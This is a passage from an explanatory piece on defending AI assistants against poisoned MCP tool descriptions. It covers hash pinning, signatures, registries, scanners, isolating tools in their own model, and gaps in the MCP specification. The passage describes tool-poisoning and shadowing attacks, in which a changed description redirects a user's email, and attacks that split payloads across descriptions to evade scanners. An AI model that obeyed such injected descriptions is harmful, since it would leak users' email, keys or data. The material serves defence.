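Without the hash, the client would have loaded the new instruction on 9 April under the approval from March. After an attempt like this, the company should block the whole server. If it blocks only the changed version, the server can restore the old description and the hash will match again.

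An attacker might search for a malicious description with the same hash as the approved one. The search would run on the attacker's own computers, where no rate limit applies, but it would need far too many tries to be practical. SHA-256, a common hash function, has 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) possible outputs, so an attacker who tried a trillion descriptions a second for a billion years would have roughly a 3 in 10⁴⁹ chance of finding a match.

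The client also has to treat a new tool as a change. Otherwise the parcel firm could leave its tracker unchanged, so the tracker's hash still matches, and add a second tool whose description redirects Dana's email.

Many users might accept the parcel tracker's new description despite the alert, since most testers in Anthropic's study approved a clearly dangerous command. Showing users the added sentence should help, but frequent harmless updates would make them careless. With 200 tools that each change twice a year, every user would see 400 alerts a year. A central reviewer could handle those changes once for the whole company.

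### What a matching hash cannot show

If the description was malicious when Dana's company approved it, the hash will keep matching the malicious text. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) describes a proposed defence called TRUSTDESC, which ignores the publisher's description and generates a new one from the tool's code. This could remove instructions unrelated to what the tool does. But TRUSTDESC needs the code, which a company usually doesn't have when the tool runs on someone else's server.

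A server can also change its behaviour without changing its description. The parcel tracker could start sharing customers' addresses with a criminal, or returning hostile text as a delivery status. If a tool runs on the company's own computers, the company can also pin a hash of the software package. The company can't check which code a remote tool is running, so it has to limit what the assistant sends to the tool and treat everything that comes back as untrusted.

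### Signatures and registries

A digital signature lets a client check who published a tool definition. The publisher creates two linked keys, keeps one private and makes the other public. It signs the hash of each definition with the private key before release, and the client uses the public key to check that the signature matches the definition it received.

This protects Dana's company from an intruder who takes over the parcel firm's server, as long as the firm keeps its private key somewhere else, but the firm itself could still sign a malicious description. Accepting every validly signed update would also weaken pinning, because the firm could then change an approved description without a new review. Huang and colleagues propose both using signatures and requiring a new registration for any change to a definition.

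A vetted registry lists tools that someone has reviewed. A reviewer can spend hours on a server that thousands of companies use, and can examine the code as well as the description. The registry can then publish the hash of the approved definition, so each client can check that it received that definition.

Without that hash, a server could give the reviewer one list and Dana's company another. The specification requires a server to return the same list on every connection but allows the list to depend on the caller's permissions. A malicious server could ignore the rule anyway.

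A catalogue listing doesn't mean that anyone has reviewed the server. Huang and colleagues report that MCP Market, a public catalogue, had more than 18,000 servers about a year after MCP's launch. They also cite a study by Hasan and colleagues, who examined 1,899 open-source servers and found general security vulnerabilities in 7.2% and tool poisoning in 5.5%.

### Scanning descriptions

A scanner can look for suspicious tool definitions before a person reads them. Invariant Labs released one ten days after its warning, and *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025) describes it as a way to detect both poisoned and changed descriptions. Huang and colleagues suggest searching for signs such as the word "password" or the names of folders that hold private keys.

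False alarms are less of a problem when scanning tool definitions than when filtering emails. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a company that scans 200 harmless definitions gets about two false alarms, and it only needs to rescan when something changes, whereas an email filter has to scan new text all day.

Scanners can still miss attacks. Legitimate descriptions often contain instructions, such as "look up the customer's number before opening an account", so the presence of commands doesn't by itself reveal an attack. An attacker with the same scanner can rewrite a description until it passes. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) describes ShareLock, an attack that spreads its payload over several descriptions. A scanner would have to examine those descriptions as a group, as with memory entries that are harmful only together.

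### Keeping servers apart

Shadowing works because the parcel firm's description and the company's email tool are in the same context. Invariant Labs recommends separating servers more strictly and controlling the data that passes between them.

Information-flow control alone doesn't solve the problem of malicious tool descriptions. FIDES's guarantees hold only if the tool descriptions are trustworthy. If the client labelled the parcel firm's description as untrusted, the description would taint the context before Dana typed anything, and the policies would block many ordinary actions.

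The client could instead give the parcel tracker its own model and context. Dana's main assistant would see only a short description written by her company, and would pass a tracking number to the separate model. That model would read the parcel firm's description, call the tool and return "in transit", "delivered", "delayed" or "unknown". Even if an attacker used the description to take over that model, they would control at most two bits of what the main assistant read and would have no access to Dana's email or contracts.

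This suits a parcel tracker because its answers are simple. It would be harder to use with a tool that drafts contracts, because the main assistant needs long passages of text from it. The company would then have to rely more on choosing a trustworthy publisher and restricting the assistant's other permissions.

### What the MCP specification requires

The current Model Context Protocol specification dates from 28 July 2026, and the project plans to release the next version on 30 March 2027. The current version's main security rules for tools are as follows.

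| | Must | Should |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | Check inputs, control access, limit the rate of tool calls and clean up outputs | Notify subscribed clients when the list of tools changes, if they offer this service |
| Clients | Treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server | Show which tools the model can use, show a call's inputs, ask about sensitive actions, let a person refuse calls and keep a log |

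These rules do not require a client to show the full description, pin it, verify a signature or ask for approval again after a change. A client can therefore follow every mandatory rule and still load a changed description under an old approval. The advice to show a call's inputs would have helped in Invariant Labs' test, where Cursor's dialog hid the stolen key.

A post from Model Context Protocol (2026) explains that annotations are hints, and that each client decides how much weight to give them based on what it knows about the server. A client can ignore an annotation and still use the tool, but the description is harder to ignore because the model needs some explanation of what the tool does.

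The earlier version, Model Context Protocol (2025), states the broader principle that users must understand and explicitly consent to all data access and operations. A dialog that shows only a tool's name cannot meet that standard.

The mandatory limit on tool calls applies to servers, so a malicious server can ignore it. Even if the parcel firm's server enforced the limit, a tool description could redirect Dana's email without any call to the parcel tracker. The company's email server would count one call, for an email Dana had asked her assistant to send.
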